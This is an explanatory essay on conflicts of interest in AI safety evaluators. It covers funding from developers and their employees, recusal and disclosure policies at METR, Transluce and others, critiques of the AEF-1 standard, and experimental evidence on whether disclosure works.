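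The mathematician had to guess who the sponsor was but took part anyway, so Epoch AI might not have lost many mathematicians by disclosing it. But colleagues who were less suspicious or knew less about the industry did not get to make the same choice. An organisation should not rely on contributors to work out who its sponsor is.

An organisation can fairly expect contributors to a capability test to know that developers in general will benefit, but not that one company will own the questions, read most of the answers and have this access when its rivals do not. Epoch AI's confidentiality rules also gave its contributors reason to believe the opposite. The more an arrangement differs from what a reasonable contributor would assume, the more prominently the organisation needs to explain it. For a benchmark of dangerous abilities, it should explain even the general benefit to developers, since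 some people will join only because they hope to slow those developers down.

### Donors, colleagues and Mechanize

Donors and colleagues can also feel that an organisation has used their support for something they did not choose. In April 2025, Besiroglu and two other Epoch AI researchers, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, launched Mechanize, a company that builds simulated work tasks for training AI agents. Its stated goal is to automate all work. Some people who had thought of Epoch AI as a safety organisation complained that charitable money had helped prepare the founders for a business meant to speed up AI.

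Donors have a weaker claim than the FrontierMath contributors. Giving general support does not entitle donors to a say in where staff work next, and an organisation can't own what its researchers learn. But donors can reasonably expect to know what the organisation is for, and Epoch AI now states publicly that it is neutral on AI progress. Coefficient Giving made its largest listed grant to Epoch AI in October 2026, so Mechanize evidently did not deter Epoch AI's biggest donor. Someone who gave a few hundred dollars or accepted a lower salary to slow AI down may have felt differently.

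A mathematician who agreed to write problems for Epoch AI has not agreed to write them for a company that its former staff founded. So when staff leave, contributors' unpublished problems, drafts and contact details should stay with the organisation.

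## Handling ties that run through donors, investors and staff

A safety organisation that takes no money from developers can still have reasons to care how well those companies do. Its donors may own shares in them, and its researchers may have worked for one or hope to. These people can affect the organisation's judgement without any developer asking them to.

### Gifts from employees

Transluce received 32% of its 2025 revenue from Anthropic employees and 6% from OpenAI employees. These were unrestricted donations from the employees' personal holdings, and no developer gave anything itself. The share of Transluce's revenue that came from developers was therefore 38% if employees' donations are counted and zero if they are not.

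METR says it does not accept donations made "by or at the direction of" frontier companies' employees, so an employee presumably can't get round the rule by asking a charitable fund to make the gift.

The case for accepting employees' donations is that employees can act independently of their company. Many donors worry about what their employer is building, and some would welcome a harsh report on it. A company also can't easily order its staff to stop giving. But a report that lowers the share price leaves employees who hold shares with less to give, even if none of them resents it. If Anthropic's shares halved and its employees cut their donations in proportion, Transluce would lose 16% of its revenue.

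Refusing the employees' money would also be expensive. Transluce's other funders provided 62% of its revenue in 2025 and would have to give about 61% more to replace it.

Transluce publishes only the totals, so readers can't tell whether the 32% came from one person or fifty. A single donor who provides a third of an evaluator's income has as much influence as a large foundation, but fifty donors are unlikely to withdraw together over one report. An evaluator could publish the number of employee donors and the share that came from the largest without naming anyone.

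Transluce also counts donors as developer employees only if they worked for a developer when they gave. Someone who resigns from Anthropic in June and donates the proceeds of Anthropic shares in July is not counted, although the money comes from the same source as a current employee's would. METR's published rule likewise mentions only employees. It would be safer to ask how donors made the money and whether they still hold shares in a developer.

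These definitions will soon matter more. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reported on 5 November that Anthropic planned to list its shares later that month, in what could be the largest share offering ever. A listing makes it much easier for employees to turn shares into donations. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that the chief executive of Coefficient Giving expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI both list. Safety groups would receive only part of that projected sum, but Stan reasonably concludes that outside scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on what those companies are worth.

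### Foundations and investors

METR's rule against gifts from AI developers' employees does not cover investors. METR thanks the Survival and Flourishing Fund for recommending grants to it, and *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, an article in a newsletter about the AI industry, names Jaan Tallinn, an early Anthropic investor, as one of that fund's backers. METR also receives money from pooled funds, which combine many people's donations. These could include money from a developer's employees, even though the funds' managers choose the recipients. METR could ask those managers to keep such money out of its grants, or at least to disclose the amount.

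An early investor may have far more at stake than any one employee. According to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, Tallinn is also the main funder of SaferAI, which rates twelve AI companies on 65 criteria. An Anthropic researcher sits on SaferAI's advisory board and has advised on the rating method. SaferAI consistently ranks Anthropic first, but has lowered the company's score from 2.2 to the equivalent of 1.7 out of 5.

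Neither result shows whether the ties affect the ratings. Anthropic may rank first because it has the best safety practices, and a biased rater could lower every company's score while keeping its favourite on top. Comparing SaferAI's rankings with those of raters that have different donors would be more informative. The choice of criteria can favour a company before anyone starts grading, so keeping the Anthropic researcher away from Anthropic's grade would not be enough. SaferAI could take advice on method from people at several developers, or from none.

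The best-known family tie involves Coefficient Giving, which has funded Epoch AI and Redwood Research. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* reports that a Coefficient Giving co-founder is married to Anthropic's president and joined Anthropic's technical staff in January 2025. The article estimates that Coefficient Giving has directed about $336 million to AI safety since 2017, or 30 to 40% of the funding it could track. This estimate is uncertain because the same article later gives $336 million as the total for all causes since 2011. Still, few people dispute that the funder is very large for such a small field, and Coefficient Giving has written that AI safety needs more funders.

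A grantee can depend heavily on one funder's decisions. Redwood Research's revenue fell from $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024, when it spent $2.9 million. The fall may only reflect the timing of grants, and by September 2026 Redwood had a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. An organisation with accounts like these has good reason to consider what its main funder would like it to publish.

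The newsletter found no evidence that the co-founder's job had influenced any grant, but its claim that no mechanism exists to prevent this is too strong. Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* requires staff who investigate grants to keep a list, updated at least once a year, of relatives, romantic partners, close friends, former employers and professional mentors whose interests might overlap with their work. The legal team then chooses a remedy, considering how intense the conflict is and whether anyone else could do the investigator's work. It may tell the people approving the grant, bring in an independent reviewer, or remove the investigator from the decision.

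The policy also discourages staff from joining grantees' boards and bars them from trading shares in companies on a restricted list. It does not penalise staff for disclosing too much, but failing to disclose may count against them at work. Many safety organisations could copy these rules with few changes.

The policy works well when an investigator's friend runs the organisation applying for money, but less well for indirect ties, such as those to Anthropic. A grant investigator might have no tie to an evaluator that applies but be close to someone at the developer it evaluates. The policy asks for any other relevant interests, so the investigator should disclose this too, but might not think of it. Coefficient Giving could solve this by asking investigators about ties to any developer that an applicant evaluates. The policy also applies only to Coefficient Giving's own team, so it does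 not cover the investments of the philanthropists whose money it distributes.

Some philanthropists have moved their stakes in AI companies into charitable vehicles. Bak-Coleman anticipated this response when he mapped the ties between donors, developers and evaluators. The transfer removes most of the personal gain, but the charity still has an interest in the developer's success because its grants grow with its assets. Suppose a foundation has $2 billion, including $500 million in one developer's shares, and gives away 5% of its assets each year. If those shares lose half their value, its yearly grants fall from $100 million to $87.5 million. The foundation could end this modest interest by selling the shares.

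### The UN's scientific panel

Similar ties have caused trouble for the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which is much more prominent than any evaluator. Its 40 members come from universities, companies, governments and civil society. In September 2026, Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. In response, the UN acknowledged conflicts of interest.

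A tie through a donor usually has several links. For example, a panel member may run an institute supported by a foundation whose founder once invested in a developer. Each link needs its own evidence, and some may have ended years ago. If panel members declare their income, shares and institutional funders, outsiders can check the chain.

The UN Scientific Panel on AI had no public declarations of this kind when it issued its preliminary report. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) point out in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the report named its funders (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but gave no amounts or conditions. They add that this is not evidence of capture. The UN's *Panel Members* lists affiliations, such as a co-chair's position as co-president of the nonprofit LawZero. Readers can use an affiliation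 as a starting point, but it doesn't show who funds the organisation or what shares the member owns.

Part of the problem dates from the creation of the UN's AI panel. Governments could not agree on detailed principles, and the panel's founding document did not explain how it would make its rules of procedure, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. The UN's climate and biodiversity panels had given that job to a meeting of all their member states, and the resulting rules cover conflicts of interest. The AI panel also needed money. According to a UN transcript, when a journalist said the UN had no spare resources for the panel, the Secretary-General replied that there would be many possible sources of funding. The conflict-of-interest rules would have been easier to write before anyone knew who the donors were.

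Tucker and colleagues compare three ways of handling declarations of interest. The European Medicines Agency publishes each expert's form in a searchable database. The World Health Organization discloses members' interests ahead of meetings and reports. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change keeps the forms confidential, but a standing committee reviews them. Tucker and colleagues recommend that the AI panel publish its declarations in full and have a committee that can require people to recuse themselves from work affected by their conflicts of interest.

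They practise some of this themselves. Below the article, they disclose that one of them served on the advisory body that recommended creating the panel, and their publisher discloses that it has received money from the Omidyar Network. A small evaluator might prefer to publish staff interests by role and show the full forms only to an outside reviewer, because a complete public list would expose the finances of staff members' spouses.

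### Shares, spouses and new jobs

Apollo Research and Transluce both recuse staff with money at stake. Apollo Research recuses anyone it considers to have a financial interest in an organisation from evaluating that organisation. The published rule does not mention spouses or former jobs, though Apollo Research has shared only some details of its internal policy.

Transluce requires employees, board members and closely supervised contractors to report potential conflicts if they carry out or oversee an evaluation intended to provide public accountability. At a minimum, it recuses anyone who works for the developer or has a significant financial interest in it, including through a spouse, an equivalent partner or a dependant. It can handle lesser conflicts by giving the person's work extra scrutiny. The organisation itself holds no shares in developers and no assets directly tied to their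 value.

Transluce does not define "significant". Once developers list their shares, many people will own a little of each through index funds, and recusing all of them would be silly. A researcher with $200,000 in a fund that is 2% Anthropic holds only $4,000 of Anthropic stock, while a former employee may own shares worth several years' salary. Before a listing, that former employee could fairly say the shares were hard to sell. After the listing and any waiting period, an evaluator can require staff to sell such shares before they work on that developer.

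Evaluators inside a listed company will also learn things that could move its share price. METR was studying Anthropic's confidential data while the company prepared its listing. Coefficient Giving forbids its staff to trade on important non-public information, and an evaluator needs the same rule at least as much. The evaluator's list of stocks that staff may not trade should include rival developers and chip makers, because news that one company is pulling ahead affects their share prices too.

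METR uses a broader test, which Bak-Coleman quotes from its conflict-of-interest policy. Staff write down the full details of any potential conflict that people working on an assessment have, and how those people contributed. They then ask whether a reasonable person unaffiliated with METR who read this would "have materially less trust in the assessment". The test resembles the one government auditors use for independence in appearance, and it can cover a sibling's job or an old friendship without a separate rule for each.

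The weakness is that METR's staff have to guess how a reasonable person would react. After years of working with a colleague, they may know that she would never soften a finding, but a reader knows only that she owns the shares. METR could show the description to five people from outside the field and recuse the colleague if two of them said they would trust the report less. This would take an afternoon, and their answers would carry more weight than METR's own guess.

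Job moves are harder to regulate than shares, which can be sold. Governments have been trying to regulate them for longer than evaluators have. Former British ministers had to ask a committee called ACOBA for advice before accepting a new job, until the government abolished it in October 2025 and passed its work to other bodies. ACOBA's *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC* (2025) deals with a former prime minister's application to become a paid adviser to Anthropic. A safety organisation has no power to make former staff seek such advice, but it can require current staff to tell it when they start talking to a developer about work.

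In another British case, the chair of a government-backed innovation agency took a prominent role at Anthropic in 2026 while remaining chair. Figueiredo (2026), in *Anthropic insists job for UK innovation agency chair won't cause any conflict*, reports the company's reply to critics that he would recuse himself from any matter involving Anthropic, that the agency and the business ministry had agreed to the arrangement, and that the agency's executive would continue to make its spending decisions. Recusal of this kind works for contracts with Anthropic, but it is less clear whether it would apply when the agency considers supporting a competitor, which could affect Anthropic without involving it.

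### Bak-Coleman's criticisms

After Bak-Coleman published his map of evaluators' ties in November 2026, people involved with the AI Evaluator Forum pointed him to AEF-1, the forum's standard for independent evaluations. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) compares the 19-page standard with the conflict policy of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, which is about one page long. He argues that AEF-1 still misses conflicts that medical and scientific journals routinely cover.

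His clearest criticism concerns time. Under AEF-1's checklist, an evaluator states whether any staff on the evaluation "simultaneously work for" the developer or a direct competitor. Someone who left the developer last month can truthfully answer no. The journal *PNAS*, by contrast, asks authors about competing interests from the 48 months before they submit a paper. Bak-Coleman gives three examples of ties that the AEF-1 question misses:

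- One evaluator on METR's November assessment of Anthropic was in talks with the company about a job. METR answered "No" to the question about simultaneous employment.
- A researcher advised OpenAI on the risk of AI persuading people, and OpenAI's report on its GPT-4o model lists him as a contributor. He later co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated GPT-4o, among other models, on mental health.
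- A researcher left OpenAI for METR and then worked on METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered OpenAI. His old job does not appear in the report's AEF-1 checklist.

For the first example, Bak-Coleman links to the disclosures in METR's own assessment, so METR evidently told readers about the job talks even though the checklist did not require it to. Its answer of "No" to the checklist question was also accurate. The example is better evidence that the question is weak than that METR concealed anything.

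Disclosing the talks does not settle whether the evaluator should have stayed on the project. Because of Anthropic's redactions, readers had to rely on the judgement of the people who saw the private evidence, and one of those people might soon have been working for Anthropic. An evaluator who interpreted the private data would have had far more room to favour Anthropic than one who collected published benchmark scores. METR's own test is whether reasonable outsiders would trust the report less, and many probably would if the evaluator had interpreted the private data.

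The other two researchers' experience probably made them better at the work. A four-year look-back rule would have required them to disclose it, but not necessarily to step aside. None of the examples shows that anyone softened a finding.

Bak-Coleman also criticises how AEF-1 treats competitors. The standard bars a developer from having organisational or financial control over its evaluator, but it does not expressly bar the developer's rivals from having such control. A rival's stake only has to be disclosed. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and in November 2026 OpenAI named Goodfire as one of its embedded assessors. If Anthropic still holds the stake, a company it partly owns is now working inside its closest competitor. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that the public announcements establish the investment and the agreement, but not whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

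When American cardiologists write treatment guidelines, their rules treat a tie to any company whose product competes with one under discussion as a conflict of interest. A panel member with such a tie can join the discussion but can't vote on the recommendations it affects.

Bak-Coleman describes a hypothetical brother and sister who found an AI company with their father's investment. The brother gives his sister his shares, leaves, and starts an evaluation organisation that their father's charity funds. While he is evaluating the company, his sister offers him a job at four times his salary. Bak-Coleman says no specific question in AEF-1's checklist would catch any of this. The standard does address shares held by spouses, equivalent partners and dependants, but those categories don't include the sister.

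The case is far-fetched, and a rule covering every relative would be hard to follow because few people know what their siblings own. But Coefficient Giving already asks its grant investigators about close friends and mentors, and an evaluator could likewise ask its staff whether anyone they care about would gain or lose noticeably from an evaluation's result.

Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 lets an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. In his November essay, he asked readers how they would feel if the companies were BP and Shell and the donors' money reached the evaluators through a charity. The comparison is fair about appearances but less convincing about motives, because some investors in AI also fund evaluators out of fear of what AI could do. Readers can't weigh that fear against a donor's financial interest unless they know about the stake. Bak-Coleman used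 AI extensively to map these connections and asked readers to report mistakes, so his map is a starting point for checking them.

### Whether enough evaluators would remain

Evaluators can reply that strict exclusion would leave hardly anyone qualified to do the work. Even *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, which is very critical of the field's funding, accepts that almost everyone with the necessary skills works at a developer or close to one.

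A wider exclusion leaves fewer researchers available for each evaluation. Suppose an evaluator has 24 researchers, nine of whom worked for a developer in the past four years, three at each of three companies. If it bars researchers only from evaluating their former employers, 21 are available to evaluate any one of those companies. If it also bars them from evaluating their former employers' rivals, 15 are available, and those 15 may include no one who knows how a frontier developer trains its models.

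This is a good argument for hiring developers' former employees, but a poor one for letting them keep their shares. People can sell shares without losing expertise, and they can wait a few months before discussing a job. METR advertises base salaries competitive with those of top AI companies, which makes it more reasonable to ask its staff to do both. However, a developer can offer shares on top of a salary.

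An organisation can let people with industry ties take part but limit their role or their number. The cardiologists' rule allows them to join the discussion but not to vote. An organisation could also cap how many of them sit on each team. Outsiders can easily check a cap, but one or two forceful experts could still dominate a small group, so a cap works best alongside recusal.

State officials will soon have to choose between these approaches. California's SB 813, passed in September 2026, lets organisations earn an official designation as verifiers by showing expertise, independence and documented methods, as *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* explains. An Ohio bill would offer a voluntary licence to organisations that demonstrate independence from the AI industry. If officials disqualify applicants over any past job at a developer,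 they may find few competent ones, but the public will learn little about independence from a designation that ignores shareholdings.

### One researcher's declaration

Suppose the evaluator with 24 researchers agrees to test a new model from Northgate, the invented developer. Before work begins, everyone on the team fills in a form covering the past four years. One researcher declares that she left Northgate 20 months ago and still owns $250,000 of its shares. Her husband works for a rival developer and owns $80,000 of its shares. Her brother works in sales at Northgate.

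A board member who has no part in fundraising reviews the form. The table compares their decisions with the published rules of Apollo Research and Transluce.

| Declared interest | Apollo Research | Transluce | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her Northgate shares | Recusal | Recusal if the interest is significant | Recusal until she has sold them all |
| Her husband's job and shares at the rival | Not mentioned | Recusal from evaluating the rival, if the shares are significant | Disclosure, and no part in writing the conclusions |
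| Her former job at Northgate | Not mentioned | Extra scrutiny or recusal, depending on the case | A colleague checks a sample of her work |
| Her brother's job | Not mentioned | Extra scrutiny or recusal, depending on the case | Disclosure, and no contact with him about the project |

Her brother and her old friendships might make her lenient towards Northgate, while her husband's shares could rise in value after a damaging report. The board member doesn't assume these influences cancel out. She sells her shares and joins the project a week late. Her knowledge of Northgate's safeguards is useful, so she helps design the tests and marks 120 records of the model's behaviour as safe or dangerous.

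In the third week, a Northgate recruiter writes to her. She is interested, so she tells the board member that day and leaves the project before replying. If she had declined at once, she could have reported the message and stayed on the project.

A colleague with no ties to Northgate or its rivals then marks a random 30 of her 120 records without seeing her answers. He marks seven as dangerous, where she had marked three. Competent people disagree about such records, so the difference may be honest, but it's too large to ignore. He marks the other 90 as well, and the report uses his answers throughout. He also checks whether the tests she designed leave out any weakness that a former Northgate employee would know about.

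The report's account of this can be short:

> One researcher who helped design our tests worked for Northgate until 20 months before the project and sold her shares before joining it. Her husband works for a competing developer and owns shares in it, and her brother works for Northgate. She left the project when she decided to discuss a job with Northgate. A colleague without such ties reviewed her tests and replaced all her scores.

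In line with METR's test, the evaluator can show this paragraph to a few outsiders and ask whether it lowers their trust in the findings. If it does, someone else may need to redesign the tests. If the researcher takes the job, the evaluator should ask Northgate not to make her its contact for about a year, because her former colleagues might find it awkward to press her for evidence.

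## Disclosing funding and other interests

Disclosure gives readers the facts they need to judge whether an evaluator handled a conflict of interest well. They cannot judge this if the evaluator keeps a conflicted researcher off a project without telling anyone outside. Disclosure is also easier than recusal or a cap on income, so an organisation may be tempted to do nothing else.

### What to disclose, and to whom

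An organisation should disclose the same facts about its funding in several places, in different amounts of detail. Readers of its website want to know how much it depends on developers in general, while readers of one of its reports want to know who paid for that report.

| Where or to whom | What to disclose | When |
|---|---|---|
| The organisation's website | The conflict policy, each funder with the amount and period, the developer share with and without employees' gifts, and the value of free tokens | Within a month of a gift or contract, with totals every year |
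| Each publication | Who paid and how much, the funder's rights over the text, in-kind support, money from the funder's rivals, and the interests of the people who did the work | In the first public version, including a preprint |
| Reviewers | The same statement, plus any contract terms that affected the methods | Before they agree to review |
| Journalists | One sentence on who paid, and any other tie to the companies in the story | In the press release and before any interview |

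A list of funders can reasonably leave out very small sums, but a report about a company should mention any payment from that company, however small, because the reader may care more about the relationship than the amount.

On its main page, METR names many of its funders, without amounts, and promises to disclose in its reports any conflict of interest that it has not mitigated. METR therefore decides whether it has mitigated a conflict well enough, and readers may never learn about the conflicts it considers mitigated. A short description of those conflicts would let readers check that judgement.

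SecureBio asks for funding to cover its costs in some engagements with companies and takes none in others. It discloses funding, or the lack of it, in every public report. Stating that there was no funding is useful because otherwise a reader can't tell whether the work was unpaid or the report failed to mention the funding.

Anything that would change how much a reader trusts the main finding should appear near the top. METR opened its November assessment of Anthropic with a summary of the company's redactions, but disclosed one evaluator's job talks with Anthropic in a later section on process, which many readers would not reach.

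News stories reach far more people than the reports they describe. When the Associated Press covered that assessment, Chan and Huamani explained METR's donations and free tokens in one sentence. An organisation can make this easy by including such a sentence in its press release and in the caption of any chart it expects people to share.

### The AEF-1 standard

The most specific rules for AI evaluators come from the AI Evaluator Forum, which Transluce founded and chairs. The forum published *AEF-1: Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations* on 4 December 2025, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. SecureBio helped write the standard and describes its compliance under five headings: access and resources, conflicts of interest, analytic autonomy, transparent methods and results, and protection of sensitive information.

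The rules on conflicts of interest include these:

- The developer of the system must not exercise organisational or financial control over the evaluator (requirement 2.2).
- The evaluator must publish and implement a conflict of interest policy for its independent evaluations (requirement 2.3).
- In each evaluation, the evaluator must clearly disclose potential conflicts relevant to it (requirement 2.4).

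Transluce wrote its own policy to satisfy requirement 2.3. Outsiders can easily see whether an evaluator has published a policy, but not whether it has implemented one. Yearly figures help, because an evaluator that reports them has evidently tracked who its donors work for. A record of changes also helps, since an evaluator could otherwise loosen a rule just before accepting money that the old rule would have forbidden. SecureBio says it will keep a time-stamped log of changes to its practices.

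AEF-1 comes with a checklist that an evaluator fills in for a particular evaluation and publishes with the results. The fixed questions make it easier to compare evaluators and to notice omissions, which show up as blank answers.

An evaluator can answer every question on the checklist truthfully and still leave out something important, as Bak-Coleman showed with the question about simultaneous employment. But requirement 2.4 is broader than the checklist and covers all "potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation". An evaluator that treats the questions as a minimum will disclose job talks anyway, as METR did. The forum could close most of this gap by adding one question: in the past 48 months, has anyone working on this evaluation been employed or paid by the developer or a competitor, or discussed a job with either?

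In its September letter, the AI Evaluator Forum cited Transluce, METR and SecureBio as early adopters of AEF-1. Adoption is voluntary, and the forum wants conditions like those in AEF-1 to be "increasingly standardized, codified, and enforced".

### What journals require

Medical journals have asked authors similar questions for decades. Many use a form from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE). Authors list all support for the work itself, including money, study materials and help with writing, no matter when they received it. They then list other ties from the past 36 months to any organisation whose interests the paper could affect. These include grants, consulting fees, paid travel, patents, shares, seats on boards, and gifts of equipment or services.

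The committee also expects authors to describe the sponsor's role in designing the study, analysing the data, writing the paper and deciding to submit it, or to state that it had none. It advises them to avoid agreements that let a sponsor interfere with their access to the data or their freedom to publish. It treats deliberate failure to report a relevant interest as misconduct.

A researcher who left a developer 40 months ago would have to report the job under the 48-month rule at *PNAS*, but not on the ICMJE form. The longer period suits AI well because it covers most of the time in which employees' shares have become valuable. In December 2026, it would go back to December 2022, just after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

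The journals' rules mainly concern authors and individual papers. AEF-1 goes further in some respects by also covering the organisation, which must have a policy and be free of the developer's control. However, a journal has an editor who can reject, correct or retract a paper, while a safety organisation that publishes on its own website has to enforce the rules itself.

Strict rules also fail if authors ignore them, as the study of social media papers showed.

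### Two statements for one report

Suppose the invented evaluator with $8 million in revenue has finished its paid test of Northgate's unreleased model. It could write this at the end of its report:

> We thank Northgate for its support of this work.

The sentence is true. But "support" could mean a fee, free tokens or a helpful telephone call, and a reader can't tell whether Northgate approved the text. The acknowledgement that Epoch AI added to its FrontierMath paper had the same fault. An adequate statement takes about 150 words, plus the earlier paragraph on the researcher who had ties to Northgate and a rival:

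> Northgate paid us $400,000 to test this model between 3 and 28 August 2026. The fee was about 5% of our revenue for the year. Northgate also gave us free use of the model, which would have cost about $60,000 at its usual prices, and we used it only for these tests. We received half the fee before testing began and half when it ended, and neither payment depended on our findings. We chose the tests and wrote the report. Northgate saw a draft and removed two passages that described its safeguards, but it could not change our wording or stop publication. Neither passage affects our conclusions. Since August 2022, we have received nothing else from Northgate, other developers, their employees or foundations linked to them. We would like to test Northgate's next model but have no agreement to do so. The contract is on our website.

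The share of revenue matters as much as the fee, because $400,000 would be trivial to a large consultancy but could keep a four-person group in business. The sentence about the next model is there because Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 cannot deal with the hope of future access. Disclosure doesn't remove that hope, but it reminds readers that the evaluator still has something to lose after being paid in full.

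Part of the statement helps the evaluator. A reader who saw only the acknowledgement might assume that Northgate had approved every word, and the longer version rules that out.

### Authors who could profit from their own advice

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026) is an example of unusually full disclosure. The paper ranks ways to protect AI systems from theft and attack, using the views of more than 20 leaders in industry, government and other fields. Its twelve authors include three employees of Irregular, a company that tests and audits developers' security, and several researchers at RAND, a policy research institute.

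The disclosure first states that three authors work for Irregular, and that two of them co-founded the company and own shares in it. It then lists the recommendations that could bring Irregular more business, including standards for security testing and protocols for auditing AI companies. It also states that Irregular's researchers helped design the interviews and the workshop used to produce the rankings. A fourth author co-founded Watertight AI, which makes tools for monitoring AI agents, and the paper similarly discloses how its chapter on agents could help that company.

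With this disclosure, a sceptical reader can see which rankings to examine and that the design of the workshop is a possible source of bias, which the authors' affiliations alone would not have shown. Specifications for top-tier security testing came second in the paper's list of the most cost-effective priorities, and auditing protocols came seventh in its list of the most important. Both would create work for Irregular, though the leaders who took part may have ranked them highly for good reasons.

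RAND also had independent reviewers examine the paper. The reviewers had to disclose their own relevant ties, had no financial interest in organisations the paper could affect, and received the full disclosure statement before they started. RAND asked them whether the methods could systematically favour outcomes that would benefit the authors with conflicts of interest, and whether the evidence supported the recommendations. Few safety organisations take all these steps, although most could.

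The statement still leaves out figures for the shares and for Irregular's income from developers. It covers only four of the twelve authors, although another works for Palo Alto Networks, a large cybersecurity company that could also gain from more spending on AI security.

Gekker and colleagues justify showing reviewers the disclosure on the grounds that, according to research they cite, knowing about authors' conflicts "sharpens their scrutiny", but the experimental evidence is much less encouraging.

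### Experiments on disclosure

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, tested how disclosure affects the person giving advice. Students guessed how much money was in jars of coins they had seen only briefly and from a distance, with advice from another student who had examined the jars closely. The guessers earned more for accurate guesses. Some advisers also earned more when the guess was accurate, and others when it was high. In half of the pairs where the adviser gained from a high guess, the guesser learned how the adviser was paid.

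Advisers paid for accuracy suggested about $16.50 on average. Those paid for high guesses suggested about $20 when the guesser didn't know about the conflict of interest and about $24 when the guesser did, so disclosure made the advice more biased. Guessers who knew about the conflict trusted the advice less and guessed about $6 below it, instead of about $3. But this did not make up for the extra $4 of exaggeration, and their guesses were worse than those of guessers who didn't know about the conflict.

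Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers may exaggerate because they expect the other person to discount what they say. They also suggest that advisers may feel a warning has fulfilled their duty, leaving the other person responsible for the rest. An evaluator that had written a long and honest funding statement could feel similarly relieved of responsibility when making a close call in its conclusions.

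For *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures* (2012), Kesselheim and colleagues sent 503 American internists summaries of made-up trials of three invented drugs, and 269 replied. They randomly varied how rigorous each trial was and whether the summary named a drug company as the funder, named the government's National Institutes of Health (NIH), or mentioned no funder.

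Doctors were less willing to prescribe a drug when the summary said a company had funded the trial. The odds that they would be willing were 32% lower than when the summary mentioned no funder (odds ratio 0.68, 95% confidence interval 0.49 to 0.94), and about half the odds for an NIH-funded trial (0.52, interval 0.37 to 0.71). If half of doctors would prescribe a drug after an NIH-funded trial, the second odds ratio implies that about 34% would after an otherwise identical company-funded one.

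The doctors were also much more willing to prescribe when the trials were rigorous. But they marked down company-funded trials by about the same amount whether the methods were strong or weak. That could be a mistake if they were ignoring good evidence, but it could also be sensible, because the Cochrane review found a sponsorship bias that ordinary checks of methods did not explain.

*Effect of revealing authors' conflicts of interests in peer review* (John, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2019) reports the most realistic of these experiments. From 2014 to 2018, the *Annals of Emergency Medicine* randomly chose whether reviewers would see authors' full ICMJE disclosures before reviewing a paper. The reviewers wrote about 3,000 reviews and scored each paper's quality from 1 to 5.

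The disclosures made no detectable difference to reviewers' scores. Reviewers who saw them gave an average score of 2.74, and those who did not gave 2.70. For papers whose authors had conflicts of interest, the averages were 2.96 and 2.85. The 95% confidence interval for this second difference runs from −0.05 to 0.26, so it is very unlikely that the disclosures led reviewers to mark conflicted papers down by more than 0.05 points.

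### Why the results differ

The doctors in Kesselheim's study reacted to disclosure and the reviewers in John's did not. Both groups were medical experts, but their tasks were very different. The doctors read a short summary with a single line about funding, and some could compare it with another summary that had a different funder. The reviewers had a whole manuscript, so they may have felt they could judge the work directly, and their disclosure forms covered many kinds of tie, some trivial. The doctors were also reacting to who had paid for a trial, which is easier to interpret than a list of an author's past consulting fees.

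The coin experiment instead measured the behaviour of the person disclosing. It is also the furthest from real evaluation, because the students were strangers with no reputations to protect and the guessers couldn't check the advice. An evaluator caught exaggerating could lose its donors. The students also couldn't refuse the conflict. In *Nothing to Declare*, Sah and Loewenstein (2014) found that when advisers could choose, more of them avoided a conflict if they would have to disclose it. This may be the best argument for disclosure, because a safety organisation that knows it will have to publish a contract has a reason to reject bad terms.

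None of the three original experiments established how much a careful reader should discount a finding. Suppose half of all models are safe. An independent evaluator gives a reassuring report on 80% of the safe models and 20% of the unsafe ones, while an evaluator paid by the developer does so on 85% and 35%. The table shows how likely a model is to be safe after each report.

| | Reassuring report | Alarming report |
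|---|---|---|
| Independent evaluator | 80% | 20% |
| Evaluator paid by the developer | 71% | 19% |

With these invented figures, a reader who learns about the payment should trust a reassuring report somewhat less but should believe an alarming one at least as much. A reader who distrusted all funded work would wrongly discount the alarming report too. Nobody knows the actual size of the bias in AI evaluation, so readers have to guess at it from the amount, the contract and the funder's control over the text, none of which appear in a bare acknowledgement.

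An organisation that relies on disclosure alone leaves readers to correct for a bias it could have reduced itself. The experiments suggest that readers will correct too little, too much or not at all. Brundage and colleagues sensibly want mandatory disclosure of financial relationships alongside stronger measures. These include standard terms that stop companies from shopping for lenient auditors, and cooling-off periods for people who move between auditing and industry.

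John's trial contradicts the general claim in *AI Security Priorities* that telling reviewers about conflicts of interest makes them more critical. RAND's review may still have been useful, because RAND gave its reviewers specific questions about bias, while the journal in John's trial mainly gave its reviewers extra information. Specific questions seem more likely to work, though nobody has tested them on AI safety reports. An organisation could add a third question, asking reviewers which conclusion they would change if a rival of the funder had paid for the report.

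### Funding that a contract keeps confidential

A developer may ask an organisation not to reveal a payment, perhaps because news of the work would reveal an unreleased product. An organisation may also reasonably keep funding information confidential while it negotiates a grant or to protect a donor's privacy. METR's confidentiality policy covers information about both funding and access to models, and sorts it into six levels, from public to restricted within the organisation. METR also warns its staff that confirming they don't have access to something can reveal information by exclusion.

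If an evaluator normally says "no developer paid us" but declines to comment in March, people will guess that one has. A fixed disclosure schedule helps. An organisation that publishes all new funding on the first day of each quarter can decline to answer questions in between without revealing whether it has received any.

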